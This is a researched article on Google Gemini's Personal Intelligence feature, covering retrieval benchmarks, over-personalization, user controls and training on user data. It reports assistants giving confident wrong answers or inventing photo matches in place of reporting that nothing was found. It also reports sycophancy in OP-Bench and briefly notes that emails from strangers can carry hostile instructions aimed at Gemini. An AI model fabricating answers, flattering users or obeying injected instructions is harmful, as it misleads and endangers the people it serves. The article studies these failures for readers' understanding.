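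Under the heading "Incomplete information", Venkatachary warns that users who ask for their personal information might not see all of it. He says this could be because the system did not retrieve everything relevant or drew a wrong conclusion from what it did retrieve.

On ATM-Bench's main set of 1,013 questions, the plain retrieval system that Mei and colleagues built put 69% of the necessary items among the ten it passed to the model. That is a fair result for a question that needs one item, but a serious problem for a question that needs several. If each item had a 69% chance of being found, independently of the others, the system would find all the items for a three-item question 33% of the time and for a six-item question 11% of the time. A system that searches in several rounds could do better, because one e-mail often contains the name or date needed to find the next.

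A larger search model raised the share from 69% to 75%. A model that converted the pictures themselves into vectors did much worse, at 40%. Mei and colleagues suspect that the roughly 2,500 tokens used for each picture outweighed its date and place. This matters for Gemini if it searches photos similarly, since many questions about photos depend on when or where the user took them.

Searching by meaning has another weakness on personal data. Hu and colleagues found that the questions in Life-Bench were typically closer in meaning to a wrong record than to the right one. One question is what Zosime's son wore on 12 January 2013. To answer it, a system has to know that the son is David, find the event on that date and look at his clothes in the picture. The question doesn't name David or describe the event, so the search has little to match.

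In Life-Bench, keyword search led to slightly more correct answers than dense retrieval (52% against 49%), though dense retrieval was better on questions about the details of a scene. No method got more than 56% of the relevant events into its first five results.

Counting was the hardest task. To count how often someone went swimming last year, a system has to find every swim, and missing one makes the count wrong. The best retrieval method answered 20% of the counting questions correctly. Hu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a person's entire history, so it didn't have to search. It correctly answered about 91% of the questions about single events but only 38% of the counting questions.

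Google's example of incomplete information is a summary of last month's activities. Much like the answer to a counting question, such a summary is right only if nothing is missing. The Life-Bench result suggests that better retrieval would improve these summaries but not make them reliable, because Gemini could still overlook some relevant photos even with all of them in its context window.

### When the model has the right evidence

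Researchers can separate misreading from failed searches by skipping the search and giving the model exactly the items it needs, as Mei and colleagues did with several models. Scores run from 0 to 100. Dates and amounts must match exactly, lists earn partial credit, and another language model marks the remaining answers.

| Model and evidence | Main set (1,013 questions) | Hard set (25 questions) |
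|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ten items from a search | 51.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the right items | 77.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the right items | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the right items | 86.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 with the right items | 85.3 | 74.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 27 points higher on the main set when given the right items instead of its own search results, but it still fell 22 points short of a perfect score. Searching and reading therefore caused losses of roughly the same size. On the hard set, the model lost 53 points to reading and 31 to searching.

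Stronger models read more accurately, but GPT-5 still fell 15 points short on the main set and 25 on the hard set. In one error, it added up a hotel bill from an outdated booking. The hard set is too small to rank the models precisely, because each question is worth four points. GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro there by about ten points, which is fewer than three questions.

Life-Bench shows a similar improvement with a newer Google model. Hu and colleagues could identify the exact evidence for seven of the tasks. When given that evidence, Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, answered 76% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 95%.

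Reading text in a picture remains a weak point. Zhou and colleagues included questions about things that appear only in a photo or video, such as writing on a sign. Gemini 3 Flash got 78% of these right with the person's whole history and 80% with only the relevant evidence, so the extra material caused few of the errors. In both cases it was working from written captions of the photos. With the original pictures, it scored 74%. Woodward's licence plate question is of this kind. A plate is probably easier to read than a distant sign, but the result suggests that Gemini can find the right photo and still misread the text in it.

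### Combining several details

A request such as "the photo of my sister with the cake from last summer" combines a person, a time and something visible in the picture. Xu and colleagues built assistants that could search by each of these and combine the results. The average score of their best assistant, which ran on the large open model Qwen3-235B, fell from 63.5 on requests with one kind of detail to 52.4 with two and 33.9 with all three.

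The score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the returned photos that are right, and recall is the share of the right photos that the assistant returned. Across all requests that had a matching photo, the best assistant found 72% of the right photos, but only 51% of the photos it returned were right.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of combining sources, but their results for each combination support another explanation at least as well.

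| Conditions in the request | F1 of the best assistant |
|---|---|
| Person | 93.4 |
| Time or place, and person | 80.5 |
| Time or place | 72.3 |
| Appearance, and time or place | 45.7 |
| Appearance | 37.6 |
| Appearance, time or place, and person | 33.9 |
| Appearance and person | 30.9 |

Every request that depended on what a photo looks like scored below 46, and every request that didn't scored above 72. The assistant did better on requests that combined a person and a time than on requests that specified appearance alone. Much of the apparent drop in scores from adding sources therefore comes from the visual condition, which all the three-part requests contain.

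However, combining searches can also make the results worse. For the three-part requests, the assistant scored 35.1 with only its visual search and 32.5 with all its search tools. Xu and colleagues found that it often kept only the photos that passed every search, so an error in one search removed a correct photo. If the face search misses the sister because she has turned away from the camera, the assistant discards the photo even though the date and the cake both match.

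Gemini could find the Kentucky photo mainly by place, the kind of condition that worked well in PhotoBench. A request for a photo with a particular look or mood would have been harder. Venkatachary wrote in January that showing a specific photo carried its own risks of inaccuracy, and that Google was still working on it with trusted testers.

Setoka gives cleaner evidence of how the number of records needed affects scores, because some of its questions ask for a plain fact but need one to four records to answer. On questions about records such as calls and payments, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score fell from 0.52 with one record to 0.41 with four. When the questions also required documents such as e-mails or notes, its average score fell from 0.61 with two records to 0.29 with four.

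The best method also depended on the type of question. In Setoka, a model that queried the original records directly scored 0.85 on facts in a single record, the highest result in the test, but only 0.27 when it had to reconstruct an event. For example, working out what someone was doing on the evening of 20 April may require a calendar entry, a message and a location. MemMachine, a memory system that retrieves each matching record together with others from around the same time, had the best score on such questions, at 0.46. No system scored higher than 0.28 on questions about habits, which require information about many events.

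Gemini does better at combining records than these figures might suggest, at least when the history fits in its context window. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, given a person's whole history, correctly answered 84% of the questions about single events and 75% of those that required adding up or comparing several records. Given only the relevant evidence, it got 88% and 84% right. The gap shrank from nine points to four, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in finding every relevant record in a long history.

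The memory systems that Zhou and colleagues tested did much worse on questions that required several records, where EverMemOS scored 48% and Mem0 scored 14%. But the systems used GPT-4.1-mini, which scored only 44% on those questions even when given the whole history, so the low scores are partly due to the model.

### Answering when the evidence is missing

When an assistant can't find a booking, giving an answer anyway is much worse for the traveller than saying that it found nothing. If Gemini wrongly answers "Japan Airlines to Narita", the traveller may go to the wrong check-in desk, whereas they would open their inbox if it said it had found no flight.

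Xu and colleagues tested AI assistants with requests for plausible photos that didn't exist, such as a picture of a friend at a party the friend had not attended. The right response was to return nothing. OpenAI's o3 did so for 33% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.5 for 13%, and the assistant that performed best overall for only 7%.

The researchers also tested the built-in photo search on six flagship phones. The phones correctly returned nothing for 49% to 82% of the impossible requests. But an empty result often meant the search had failed, since a matching photo existed at least 63% of the time when a phone returned nothing. The assistants found more of the photos people wanted than the phones did, but they also reported more matches that didn't exist.

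Zeng and colleagues also found that as factual questions required more records, the five memory systems kept answering about as often but made more mistakes. The model that queried the records directly answered less often. When that model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it answered 90% of the questions that needed one record and 42% of those that needed four.

Reporting when it has found nothing is therefore an important part of Gemini's reliability, but Google has not published figures on how often it does so. In the Tokyo flight case, Gemini gave a definite wrong answer.

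### When Gemini knows the user but not the place

Recommending a closed T-shirt shop to Johnson was a different kind of error. Gemini had apparently identified what she wanted and which neighbourhoods she already knew, but it got a public fact wrong. Google's own Maps listing correctly showed that the shop had closed.

The answers in all four research tests come from the personal data alone, so the tests don't measure whether an assistant gets outside information right, such as whether a shop is open. An assistant that recommends closed shops could still score 100 on ATM-Bench.

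Personal data can also make an error about public facts more convincing. A recommendation that reflects where someone used to live and how they like their coffee looks carefully researched, but details from Gmail or Photos aren't evidence that a café is open. The user has to check that separately, as Johnson did.

Her bike route failed at another point, because the link didn't open the route Gemini had described. Gemini may have understood her request and even known the roads, but the answer was no use to her without a working link to that route.

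### How far the research applies to Gemini

The models in these tests are mostly smaller or older than the ones people now use in the Gemini app. Hu and colleagues ran their main comparison of retrieval methods on Gemma 3 12B. Zeng and colleagues used only open models, one of them small enough for a phone. PhotoBench included no Gemini models, and the only Gemini models in ATM-Bench were 2.5 models, which received the right evidence without having to search for it.

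In newer tests, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, and Hu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models did well when they could read a whole history, but neither paper includes Gemini 4. The questions differ from those in ATM-Bench, so the scores can't be compared directly to measure progress.

Gemini can probably also search better than many of the systems in these tests, because it can search in several rounds. Searching again made little difference in ATM-Bench, where a version of Mem0 that could rewrite its query and repeat the search scored 43.5 on the main set, against 41.5 for a version that couldn't, and did no better on the hard set. But both versions used Qwen3-VL-8B to answer, and a stronger model would probably make better use of a second search.

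The test data, however, is easier to work with than a real account. Each invented person in Life-Bench has only about 250 photos, and Setoka covers two months. To protect privacy, ATM-Bench used a model to rewrite each e-mail in a few sentences. The rewritten e-mails average 101 tokens and leave out most of the clutter that makes a real inbox harder to search. Gemini could therefore do worse on a real account with 40,000 e-mails than on a small test history.

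The test questions may also be harder than those people usually ask. If most users only want to find a receipt or a booking, they will get better results than the average score on questions about habits and counts suggests. Google has not published the mix of questions people ask with Personal Intelligence turned on.

For these reasons, the scores are poor estimates of how often Gemini is wrong. The order of difficulty is more likely to carry over. Questions about single facts were easier than those that needed several records, and questions that asked for complete lists or counts were harder still. This pattern appeared with real and invented data and with quite different search methods. It also appeared in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so small models alone are unlikely to explain it.

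Researchers could test the Gemini app without access to its internal workings. Xu and colleagues tested the six phones this way, loading the same albums onto each one and using a script to run their requests through the phone's own photo search. A similar test of Gemini would need accounts with known e-mails, photos and histories. Researchers would also have to check public facts on the day of the test, because a restaurant, for example, may have closed since they wrote the question.

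## When personal data is misread or used where it does not belong

Gemini can find the right e-mails and photos and still misuse them. It may draw a false conclusion about the user, for example that they like heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for their brother. It may also use a true fact where it is irrelevant, such as the user's job as a software engineer in an answer about dinner.

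These errors need different remedies. A user can correct a false conclusion, for example by telling Gemini that they don't like heavy metal. The software engineer has nothing to correct, because Gemini is right about the job but has to get better at judging when it is relevant.

Google calls the irrelevant use of personal data over-personalization. In the launch post, Woodward describes it as the model making "connections between unrelated topics". Venkatachary also calls it "tunnel vision", where the model relies too heavily on a conclusion about the user where that isn't appropriate.

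### The golf argument

Woodward gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. Gemini may assume that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. Woodward doesn't spell out the model's reasoning, but it probably amounts to this:

1. The user has hundreds of photos from golf courses.
2. People take photos of what they love.
3. These photos are about golf.
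4. So the user loves golf.

The first premise is true. The second is often true, and it holds for this user, who has the photos because he loves his son. The third is false because the photos are about days out with his son, who happens to play golf.

The false premise that the father enjoys golf is easy to miss because a program that labels each photo "golf course" already puts the focus on golf. More photos from the son's games wouldn't show whether the father enjoys golf, since the family would have them either way. A booking for a round he played without his son would be much better evidence.

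Gemini could still over-personalize after drawing the right conclusion. For example, it might learn that the son is the golfer and then suggest a golf resort for his parents' wedding anniversary.

### False conclusions on Google's list

In his January paper, Venkatachary lists the mistakes Google knew about at launch. Apart from incomplete retrieval and tunnel vision, they have six causes.

| Cause | Google's example | What Gemini missed |
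|---|---|---|
| Another person's tastes | Suggests heavy metal concerts | The tickets were a present for the user's brother |
| A purchase taken for a completed act | Recommends the next book in a series | The user returned the first book the next day |
| Mixed-up dates | Treats a graduate application deadline as past | The deadline is still to come |
| Misread family ties | Takes a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend | The actual relationship |
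| Missed life changes | Suggests an anniversary dinner | The couple have separated |
| Forgotten corrections | Suggests a steakhouse | A week earlier, the user said they don't usually eat steak |

The concert tickets and the returned book both show how little a receipt proves. Better searching could fix the book error, since the shop probably sent an e-mail about the return. It would help less with the shared YouTube accounts that Venkatachary also mentions. If a whole household watches on one account, the history may contain nothing that separates a parent's viewing from a teenager's.

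A mistake about a relationship can spread to other answers. Suppose a user's wife writes "Mum is coming on Sunday", meaning her own mother. If Gemini interprets this as the user's mother, it may then misread presents, photos and travel plans that involve either woman.

Life changes are probably the hardest cause to deal with, because the evidence of the old situation can far outweigh the evidence of the change. A long marriage leaves hotel bookings, joint trips and a restaurant reservation every year, but a separation may leave no message that mentions it. Ten anniversary dinners over nine years, the last of them a year ago, would get profile scores of 0.86 for support, 1.00 for duration and 0.37 for recency under Zhou and colleagues' method, with the same constants as in the train example. The average is 0.74, almost as high as the 0.81 for a current liking for trains.

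Some of these mistakes also hurt much more than others. Most people would laugh off a mistaken suggestion to see a heavy metal band. But a suggested anniversary dinner could upset someone whose partner has just died, even if Gemini makes that mistake very rarely.

Gemini may repeat the steakhouse suggestion because it didn't keep the user's correction, or because it kept the correction but didn't apply it to a new question. Venkatachary says such repeats often happen with more ambiguous prompts, which fits the second explanation, since a request for "somewhere nice on Friday" doesn't mention steak. The old steakhouse receipts are also still in the user's inbox, so a new search can bring them up again despite the correction.

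### Coffee shops in Australia

Venkatachary gives three examples of tunnel vision. A user who likes coffee shops asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. An e-mail about a user's job leads Gemini to relate its answers to their work as a software engineer. A user with a marathon coming up asks which socks to buy, and Gemini suggests only running socks.

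All three facts are true, and two are relevant to the question. A coffee lover would probably welcome a good café in Melbourne, and a marathon runner needs running socks. Gemini's mistake is basing the whole answer on one fact.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees to which a preference can influence an assistant's answer. The assistant can ignore the preference, let it support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate. They use the term "filter bubble" for the error of letting a preference dominate when it should only have supported the answer or played no part. The Australian itinerary is a clear example. The opposite error is under-personalization, where the assistant ignores a preference that the user wanted it to use.

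People and models received a question with one preference and chose which of the three uses was right. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the models had been instructed to check whether the preference applied. When a question came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people dismissed all of them in 75% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

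Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their figures only partly support this, because the smallest model did worst when there was one preference. The models they tested are now old, and none were Gemini models.

### OP-Bench and newer tests

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) is the first test designed to measure over-personalization. It has 1,700 questions about 20 users, whose histories come from long written conversations. The test covers three problems: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving similar answers to different questions, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or fairness. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer does not mention cooking.

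The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Qwen3 models without memory and with each of five memory systems. Scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory. The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, out of 100.

| What the test measures | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out personal details on unrelated topics | 99.6 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
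| Leaving them out on topics that only look related | 95.2 | 40.2 | 22.4 |
| Varying the answers to similar questions | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.3 |
| Resisting the user's factual errors | 88.6 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| Overall | 70.6 | 52.1 | 33.1 |

At least in the first two rows, a model without memory gets nearly full marks without showing any judgement, because it knows nothing about the user and so cannot bring up their cooking. Comparing the memory systems with each other is more informative. MemU, which summarizes and organizes what it knows about a user, did worse than a system that only retrieves old messages. If this also holds for Gemini, Google's stored insights may be more likely than plain e-mails to turn up where they don't belong.

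Hu, Long and colleagues suggest that the errors occurred because the memory systems returned entries even when nothing was relevant, and the models then gave those entries too much weight. A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each token of the input contributes to the next token of the answer. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that the models gave more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the user's question. This is consistent with the errors but doesn't prove that attention caused them.

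All six models are at least a generation behind those now in the Gemini app. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including two from the Gemini 3 generation that ran Personal Intelligence at its launch. It measured how often a model used a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life, and how often it failed to make full use of a memory it needed.

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Missed a useful memory |
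|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23% |

The failure rates in the first column are much higher than what a user would notice in daily life, because the researchers searched for cases that caused models to fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. But every model faced the same cases, and both Gemini models used irrelevant memories far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was also slightly better at using the relevant ones. Gemini's frequent use of irrelevant memories was therefore not simply a side effect of being helpful.

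### Attempts to fix it

The simplest remedy is to give the model only memories that closely match the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this, using cosine similarity to measure the match. With a strict threshold, the average rate of irrelevant use fell from 50% to zero, but the rate of missed useful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Choosing personal data by its similarity to the question also fails when the question only looks personal. If someone who loves coffee asks how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, their café visits would closely match the question but wouldn't help answer it.

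Other methods either condense the memories or let the model see them but make it check them first. Hu, Long and colleagues tested five such methods. Some raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but often lowered scores on LoCoMo, a test of whether an assistant remembers what it should, by up to 8.5%. The methods that did not change LoCoMo scores improved OP-Bench scores by 6.7% at most. The researchers also report that their own filter, Self-ReCheck, reduced over-personalization by 29% and largely preserved useful personalization.

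*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps every memory but sorts them under headings such as health, employment and schedule. The best version lets the sorting model add its own headings. Across seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the rate at which models used irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. The rate at which they missed useful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

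Headings like these would partly address Android Authority's complaint that Gemini doesn't differentiate between the "work me" and the "personal me". They would help less with a fact that belongs to both work and personal life, such as a business trip over a child's birthday. The test also used at most about 16 memories per question, and Gemini may have to handle far more.

### What users prefer

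Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of Tom's Guide, writes in *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* that she stopped using the feature because it made Gemini's answers worse, not because of privacy. When she asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini told her that she would want to save time because she was going to a book fair in September to promote her book. Another reply, which she paraphrases, connected a science-fiction book she was writing with a note to her child's teacher. She says something like this happened nearly every time.

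Caswell noticed the problem when she compared her personal account with a work account that didn't use Personal Intelligence. After she turned the feature off, Gemini answered only what she asked, and she no longer had to word prompts carefully to avoid triggering an old memory.

Her experience is good evidence that over-personalization can annoy someone enough to stop using the feature. It is weaker evidence that Gmail or Photos data causes the problem, because she attributes the unwanted details to "previous chats", which Gemini can use without any connected app. The two accounts presumably also had different chat histories, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of Personal Intelligence.

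A larger study from October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, asked 87 people to compare answers to their own questions. Participants supplied a profile drawn from their ChatGPT history, some recent events and real questions they had asked. A model answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none, and participants chose the answer they would rather receive. After quality checks, the researchers had 821 judgments.

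| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the answers Gemini 3.1 Pro gave without memory, by 59.5% to 30.7%. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, they preferred the answers given with memory. This is consistent with PersistBench, which found that Gemini models are unusually prone to overusing memory.

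The percentages don't apply to ordinary questions, though, because the researchers used only the 15 pairs of answers, out of about 100 per person, in which memory had made the most difference. Participants weren't entirely consistent either. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

It can be hard to tell why someone dislikes an answer. In one of the study's examples, a participant with a presentation due the next day asked when to work on it. The answer with memory suggested noon, because the participant was usually most productive then. That was true and relevant, but the participant rated the answer without memory "much better" and gave no reason. The answer without memory had a more detailed plan, and across the study people tended to prefer longer answers with more headings. The participant may have cared about the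 plan and not the memory.

Automatic judges favoured personalization more than the participants did. In the comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, chose it 67% of the time. A company that trained its assistant with such a judge would probably teach it to bring up personal details too often.

### The case for using more context

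The main reply to these complaints is that people are tired of repeating themselves. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMA* that an assistant needs to know a user's preferences to reduce the "interaction burden", the effort of repeating the same instructions. An assistant that never used personal data would not bring up a book fair, but it would have to ask for the hotel's address every time.

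Some evidence suggests that users feel this way. Guo, He and Quan interviewed users of AI companions (chatbots that people talk to for company) for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), and one person was frustrated at having to supply the same material twice. The 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development with ChatGPT, generally valued personalization when it saved effort or supported a continuing task. They disliked it when irrelevant personal information carried over from one conversation to another. Caswell likewise wants an assistant to remember her writing tone and formatting habits, and kept ChatGPT's memory on.

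Personalization may contribute less to an assistant's appeal than its users think. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions or had information from a survey, and others had neither. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed. However, an assistant that gives relationship advice has fewer chances to save people work than one that can look up a booking.

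The reply is a good defence of retrieving the hotel booking, which the user would otherwise have to type in, but not of an itinerary full of coffee shops, since the user never had to repeat anything about coffee. Liu and colleagues themselves note that many of the signals people give reflect a particular situation rather than a lasting preference.

### What a rule for staying silent would need to know

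According to Woodward, Google tries to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, though Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks. This rule wouldn't prevent most of the errors on Google's own list, because they involve topics that aren't sensitive, such as socks and coffee.

Feng and colleagues propose a rule that starts from the wording of the question. The assistant considers how the user would have asked if they had wanted a preference to shape the answer, and compares that with what they did ask. Someone who wanted a coffee tour of Australia would probably have mentioned coffee. The rule is a form of Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

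P(intent | question, preferences) ∝ P(question | intent, preferences) × P(intent | preferences)

Suppose the user's coffee habit makes it 30% likely that they want a trip built around coffee and 70% likely that they want an ordinary one. Suppose also that people who want a coffee trip would write only "plan a trip to Australia" 5% of the time, and people who want an ordinary trip would do so 60% of the time. If the user writes only that, the chance that they want a coffee trip falls to (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 3%.

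The system uses rankings instead of exact probabilities. On questions with several preferences, it handled every preference correctly 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the best ordinary prompt tested. It also fixed about 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant.

This rule treats what the user leaves out as evidence, which could be a problem for Personal Intelligence. Google tells people they no longer need to spell out their circumstances, and the more they rely on that, the harder it is to tell from a short prompt whether they want Gemini to use their data. "My hotel" is still a clear signal, but "what kind of socks should I buy?" could come from a marathon runner who expects Gemini to know about the race.

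Guo and colleagues ask for more information about each memory. They set out five checks, and passing one cannot make up for failing another.

| Check | What the assistant has to establish | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information it is and whether it still holds | Crediting the user with their brother's taste in music |
| Permission | Whether the user has closed the subject or wants Gemini to ask first | Bringing up a divorce that the user has asked Gemini not to mention |
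| Marginal value | Whether the answer would be worse without it | Mentioning a book fair in a chicken recipe |
| Present justification | Why this is the right moment | Relating every answer to the user's job |
| Scope | How much the information really supports | Concluding from photos that a father loves golf |

The assistant then chooses whether to ignore each memory, use it silently, mention it or ask first. For the trip to Australia, it could silently choose a hotel near a good café and leave the rest of the itinerary alone. Asking first isn't always safe, because a question about a former partner reminds the user of that person.

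Dates and corrections may already be in the user's data, but Gemini can detect that a subject is closed only if the user has said so or given some other sign. Gemini could directly check how much a memory adds to an answer by writing the answer with and without it and comparing the two, but the user would have to wait longer.

Guo and colleagues put the checks into a prompt and tested it on five models in 80 invented situations, with two AI models as judges. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the judges preferred the answers written with the checks by 21 and 39 percentage points. Much of the benefit may have come from general advice on conversation in the same prompt. When the researchers removed only the rules about memory and retested two other models, the judges preferred the full prompt by only 6 and 8 points. No users judged the answers, which is a serious gap because automatic judges differed so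 much from users in the October study.

In one situation, the checks made the answer worse. A user said they had been sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the assistant had information about two worries that had kept them awake before, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Following the checks, xAI's Grok 4.6 replied that it couldn't guess what the user meant and asked what it was. Both judges preferred the answer written without the checks, which named the two worries and asked which one the user meant.

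## What users can check and control, and how Google uses the data

Users who doubt an answer from Gemini will want to know which e-mail or photo it came from. Woodward promised at the launch that Gemini would "try to" explain its sources, and Google still uses "try" on its product page.

To trace an answer, a user can ask Gemini which item it used, then open that item in Gmail or Photos. The user should open the item because the same model writes the explanation, which can also be wrong. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company collects information about the steps its systems take to answer a prompt, including the model's thinking steps. References built from that record would be more reliable than the model's own account, but Google doesn't explain how Gemini produces its references. Checking who sent a cited e-mail also helps, because mail from strangers can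 contain hostile instructions for Gemini, although Google reports that it has added protection against them.

### What a cited e-mail can prove

If Gemini tells a user that hotel check-in starts at 3 p.m. and cites the confirmation e-mail, the user can check the time in that e-mail. A later message may have changed the booking, but the user can find out with one search in Gmail.

Suppose Gemini recommends a night train on the grounds that the user likes train journeys, and cites two tickets. Both tickets are real, but they are weak evidence if the inbox also holds thirty flight bookings and a complaint to the railway about the second journey. The user needs to see the evidence against the conclusion as well as for it. Asking Gemini what in the data suggests that the user doesn't like trains may help, though Gemini could still miss the complaint.

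A preference is even harder to trace if it comes from a stored insight. Google's privacy notice lists "personalized insights" among the generated content the company collects. Gemini might have drawn an insight months ago from emails it didn't open for the current answer, so it may not be able to name them.

### What each control leaves in place

| Control | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
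|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an app from Gemini | Gemini stops drawing on the app | Gemini's record of earlier chats, and any separate connection between the app and Search |
| Regenerating an answer without personalization | The answers in that chat | All connections and saved data |
| Starting a temporary chat | Gemini answers without personalization, and Google doesn't train on the chat | A copy of the chat for 72 hours |
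| Correcting Gemini in a chat | What Gemini should assume about the user | The e-mails and photos behind the mistake |
| Deleting an e-mail or photo | Gemini loses the item, possibly days later | Chats that mention it |
| Deleting a chat | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers | The original e-mail, and any copy that a reviewer has already seen |
| Turning off Keep Activity | Google stops adding new chats to the user's activity record and, unless the user sends feedback, stops training on them | Earlier chats, and a 72-hour copy of new ones |

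Gmail and Calendar share one Workspace connection, so someone who wants Gemini to see their calendar apparently has to give it access to their inbox as well. Users therefore seem to have less precise control than Woodward suggested when he wrote that they "decide exactly which apps to connect".

If Gemini has quoted an e-mail in a chat, the quotation stays in Gemini Apps Activity even after the user disconnects Workspace. The Memory setting, if left on, lets Gemini draw on past chats, including that one. By default, Google deletes activity after 18 months, but users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

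For example, someone who wants Gemini to forget a fertility clinic appointment has to delete records in several places. The confirmation is in Gmail, there may be an event in Calendar, and any chat about the appointment is in Gemini Apps Activity. If the person connected Gmail to Search, there may be another trace in Search Services History, which is a separate record. Even after they delete all this, Gemini's answers may not change for days. If a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google can keep that copy for up to three years, though the copy is no longer linked to the person's account.

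Corrections are the easiest control to use. Woodward gives the examples "I don't like golf" and "Remember, I prefer window seats". But a correction doesn't alter the hundreds of golf photos, and Gemini doesn't always retain what users have told it. A correction probably lasts longer in the user's standing instructions, which Google keeps until the user deletes them.

Users can ask a question in a temporary chat to keep it separate from the rest of their data. Google doesn't train its models on these chats, but human reviewers may still read some of them for safety reasons. In a temporary chat, Gemini won't look up a user's hotel booking to suggest restaurants nearby.

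The Keep Activity setting controls whether Google saves a person's chats to Gemini Apps Activity and uses them to improve its AI models. As of August 2026, turning it off also made Workspace unavailable in Gemini, so users had no evident way to get answers from Gmail in the Gemini app while keeping all their chats out of training. Turning the setting back on restores Gemini's access to the apps they had connected before.

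Users can also share more than they expect when they send feedback. Woodward asked people to give over-personalized answers a thumbs-down. When someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review feedback, so a reviewer can see the personal detail that a user complained about. Google may keep what these teams review for up to three years.

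### Sensitive subjects

Woodward says Gemini avoids "proactive assumptions" about sensitive subjects such as health, but answers if asked about them. Yet Google warns that the data Gemini can use may be confidential or touch on race, religion and health.

These statements are compatible because the warning is about what Gemini can access, while the rule is about what it brings up. Neither suggests that Google removes e-mails from a clinic before connecting an inbox.

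Suppose a user has an appointment confirmation from a fertility clinic, a receipt for vitamins and several searches for prams. The rule means Gemini should not assume a pregnancy when the user asks for holiday ideas, but it can look up the appointment if they ask when it is.

Woodward's description doesn't settle what Gemini should do if the user asks it to plan Thursday, the day of the appointment. Mentioning the appointment would be stating a fact, not making an assumption, and leaving it out could lead to a scheduling conflict. But a colleague might see it if the user is sharing their screen. Woodward also names no sensitive subject other than health.

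The rule could also make some answers worse. A person with a severe nut allergy would probably want Gemini to consider it whenever they ask for a restaurant, even if the only mention of it is in an old email from a doctor. Telling Gemini directly would be safer, because Google says that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalize later answers. However, this also means that a diagnosis mentioned in passing could affect unrelated conversations.

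### What Google trains on

Google does not train its generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, Drive, Calendar, Contacts or Wallet, or on the images and audio in their Photos library. But it trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses to answer prompts, and on any media that Gemini generates from the same material. It also trains on the user's prompts, Gemini's responses and information about how the models produced them. This training happens only when Keep Activity is on.

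The word "directly" matters because the text of an e-mail can still end up in the training data. Suppose the user with the clinic appointment asks what time the appointment is, and the confirmation e-mail is only three lines long. The "summary" of that e-mail may be the e-mail itself, which can then be used for training along with the question and the answer. The thousands of e-mails that Gemini didn't use for any answer stay out of the training data.

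Woodward gave a narrower account in January, describing the training data as "limited info", such as filtered prompts and responses. His wording doesn't rule out the summaries and excerpts, but a reader of the launch post could easily conclude that Google never trains models on e-mail text.

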